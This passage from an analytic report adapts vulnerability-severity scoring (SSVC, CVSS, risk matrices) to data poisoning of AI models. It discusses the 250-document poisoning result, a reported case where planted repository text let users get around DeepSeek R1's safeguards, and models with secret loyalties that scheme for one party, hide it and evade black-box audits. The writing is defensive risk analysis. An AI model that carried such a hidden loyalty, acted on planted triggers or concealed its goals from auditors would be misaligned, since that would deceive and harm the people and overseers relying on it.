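The contractor case is the most sensitive to these changes, since four of them would reduce it to "watch". The hub case depends on the stakes, the evidence and the company's use of the file. Reversal doesn't change the result in any of the three cases because the stakes are high in all of them. If the agent's payments were easy to undo, the stakes in the hub case would be medium, and whether to act now or wait for the next update would depend on the company's readiness to restore a clean model.

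A change in the evidence can change the action whatever the other answers are. A change in the stakes can do so for 18 of the 48 possible sets of other answers, and a change in position, quantity, trigger or reversal can each do so for 9 of 72. These counts treat all 144 combinations as equally common, which they won't be among real findings. The 2021 SSVC guide recommends dropping a question that never affects the outcome, but allows for keeping one that rarely does if it settles a few important cases. The question about quantity is worth keeping because it decides the web case.

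That answer is also open to dispute. Banerjee and Aarne take the 250-document experiment to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. A developer who agreed would answer "shown" and strip out comments before the next training run. Banerjee and Aarne also report a real 2025 incident in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on the text, and users could then get around its safeguards.

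If that account is right, the behaviour survived post-training in a widely used model, which is better evidence about finished products than the 250-document experiment. But the account doesn't give the number of poisoned documents. A cautious developer would also want to rule out that the chatbot found the text through web search, which is the likelier explanation for the Pravda citations. For a jailbreak, "shown" may soon be the right answer. Diverting payments is a more complicated behaviour, and the incident provides little evidence about it.

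### Why the answers aren't multiplied

Most of the answers are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. High stakes are worse than medium stakes, but not by any particular amount. If someone turns these answers into numbers and multiplies them, the result depends on the numbers they chose.

People do this anyway. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) multiplies a flaw's CVSS score by a number that stands for its SSVC outcome, and then by one plus the estimated probability of exploitation. CERT/CC offers two sets of numbers for organisations that need to label the four outcomes, either 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 2, 5.5, 8 and 9.5, and warns that people may misuse them. Suppose that one flaw scores 9.0 in CVSS and its SSVC outcome is "defer", while another scores 4.0 and its outcome is "scheduled". If attackers are equally likely to exploit both, the last factor makes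 no difference to the ranking:

First set of numbers: 9.0 × 1 = 9, and 4.0 × 2 = 8

Second set of numbers: 9.0 × 2 = 18, and 4.0 × 5.5 = 22

Both sets put the outcomes in the same order, but the first flaw ranks higher with one set and lower with the other. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* describes its result as a heuristic, not a validated measure of risk.

CVSS also turns ordinal answers into numbers and multiplies some of them. Critics have long complained that nobody has justified the formula empirically or theoretically, and *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) repeats the complaint. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) offer a partial defence. They compared version 3 scores with the closest scores that fully agree with the recorded opinions of CVSS's maintainers, and found an average difference of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40. One of the researchers, Jonathan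 Spring, had also co-written the SSVC guide that criticises the formula. The study shows that the formula represents expert opinion well, but not that the experts are right or that their opinions about ordinary software flaws apply to poisoning.

A risk matrix, which is a table that gives a priority for each combination of frequency and severity, can rank hazards in the wrong order even though it uses no arithmetic. Krisper repeats an example with two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the second would arguably get the higher rating because each spill is bigger, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen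 pairs of hazards.

The seven questions also end in a lookup table, so this criticism applies to them. If all 144 combinations were equally common, two findings picked at random would lead to the same action about 45% of the time. A backdoor that could cost $450,000 and one that could cost $45 million might both count as high stakes. A team with several findings at the same level should therefore compare any loss estimates it has and the cost of each fix. The SSVC guide likewise lets organisations use costs to order work within one outcome.

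Krisper would replace ordinal scales with ranges and probability distributions. That would be better if the data existed, but although researchers have estimated an inclusion probability for one open pipeline, nobody has a usable figure for how often people attempt these attacks. Spring and colleagues argue in the SSVC guide that numbers are more useful when data are available and people agree on how to measure, and that vulnerability management meets neither condition yet. For now, the available numbers are best used to answer questions such as whether an agent's possible losses count as high.

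### What attackers can afford

Defenders rarely know an attacker's budget, and a rich attacker can make more attempts or bribe an employee. Banerjee and Aarne describe three levels of attacker. The lowest has roughly ten experienced professionals and up to $1 million, the middle has about 100 people and up to $10 million, and the highest has 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion.

The seven questions are about the attacker's position instead of budget, partly because money seems to matter little in the web case. At an invented price of $1 per comment, even the higher estimate from the section on quantity would come to only $210,000, which an attacker at the lowest level could afford. With a bigger budget, the attacker still wouldn't know whether 250 documents are enough to plant a useful backdoor in a very large model.

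The attacker's budget matters more for attacks that need an employee's login. A state intelligence service may be able to recruit an employee or break in, so a developer that expects such an attacker should treat the login as obtainable. If the quantity is shown, the trigger is reachable and the harm is serious, the action rises from "watch" to "fix in the next training run". Banerjee and Aarne think nation states are the attackers most likely to tamper with AI models. They doubt criminals will bother, because ransomware and data theft pay better. The stricter action is therefore reasonable for developers of the most capable models, but probably excessive for a shop that fine-tunes a small model to answer questions about deliveries.

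### What customers can't find out

A company that rents access to a model knows what its own agent can do and what text the agent reads, but it knows little about how the developer trained the model. It may therefore be unable to confidently answer the questions about quantity, reversal and evidence.

Asking the developer may not help, because it may claim trade secrecy. Spring and colleagues considered that argument for algorithms in the 2020 paper. They thought its success would depend on the country, and that it would be weaker where people have a strong legal right to an explanation. Training data may be even harder to obtain, since it reveals more about how a developer competes.

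Cautious default answers partly solve the problem of missing information. Under the SSVC guide, organisations that don't know how exposed a system is should assume it is open to attack, and those that know nothing about where a device is used should assume a major risk to safety. The guide has no such default for exploitation, which is rated "none" if a proper search finds nothing.

The same approach works here. The rater treats an unknown position as obtainable, an unknown trigger as reachable, unknown stakes as high, and an unknown chance of reversal as "not ready". After a proper search, they can answer "not shown" for quantity and "inferred" for evidence. A customer who uses these defaults to rate web poisoning gets "watch", the same result as the developer.

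But the developer might have private tests showing that the attack works, and the customer would then be too relaxed. The customer can protect itself without the developer's help by limiting what its agent can pay. Developers could also publish the action they chose while keeping the data secret. The SSVC guide encourages suppliers to publish their priorities, partly because customers could use them to break ties.

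### Secret loyalties

Rating by present evidence works badly for a disaster that nobody has seen. Banerjee and Aarne, in their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call models with sophisticated secret loyalties the "most severe long-term threat" among the attacks they consider. Such a model would scheme on behalf of one person, company or state in many situations, without a trigger. They wrote that current models lacked the necessary abilities but might develop them soon. They don't discuss severity ratings, but their argument implies a serious objection to the seven questions.

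No known product has such a loyalty, so the action is "record". A developer could name its own pipeline as the target, but the action would then be "watch" at most, because nobody has shown how much poison the attack needs. The attacker might also be a senior executive with authority to override security controls, a position the scheme treats as privileged. The action would become more urgent only after someone found the loyalty, which the model would conceal. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained much simpler loyalties into models. Audits based only on the models' responses detected nothing until the auditors knew whom the model served, and little even then. Screening the training data did flag some of the poison.

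Waiting for evidence can mean acting on the smaller risk first, as these invented figures show. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of a $10 billion loss has an expected cost of $1 million a year. A 50% chance of losing $450,000 has an expected cost of $225,000. If people had seen only the second problem, the scheme would rank it well above the first. Cox warns that risk matrices can lead to worse-than-random decisions when more severe risks are less frequent, as they are here.

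If extreme stakes overrode every other criterion, most laboratory results would be treated as emergencies, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any poisoning method. The flaw in gradient descent received the maximum CVSS score in a similar way.

A better solution is to set aside part of the security budget for rare disasters and spend it separately from the list of findings. Banerjee and Aarne recommend several precautions that don't depend on detecting a loyalty first. For example, more than one person should have to approve each model release and any change to the training data, and developers should keep tamper-resistant logs and signed copies of the weights. These precautions also make ordinary sabotage by employees harder, so the money isn't wasted if nobody attempts a secret loyalty. The seven questions can't determine how much to set aside, because that depends on how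 likely the developer thinks a disaster is and how much it would pay to avoid one.
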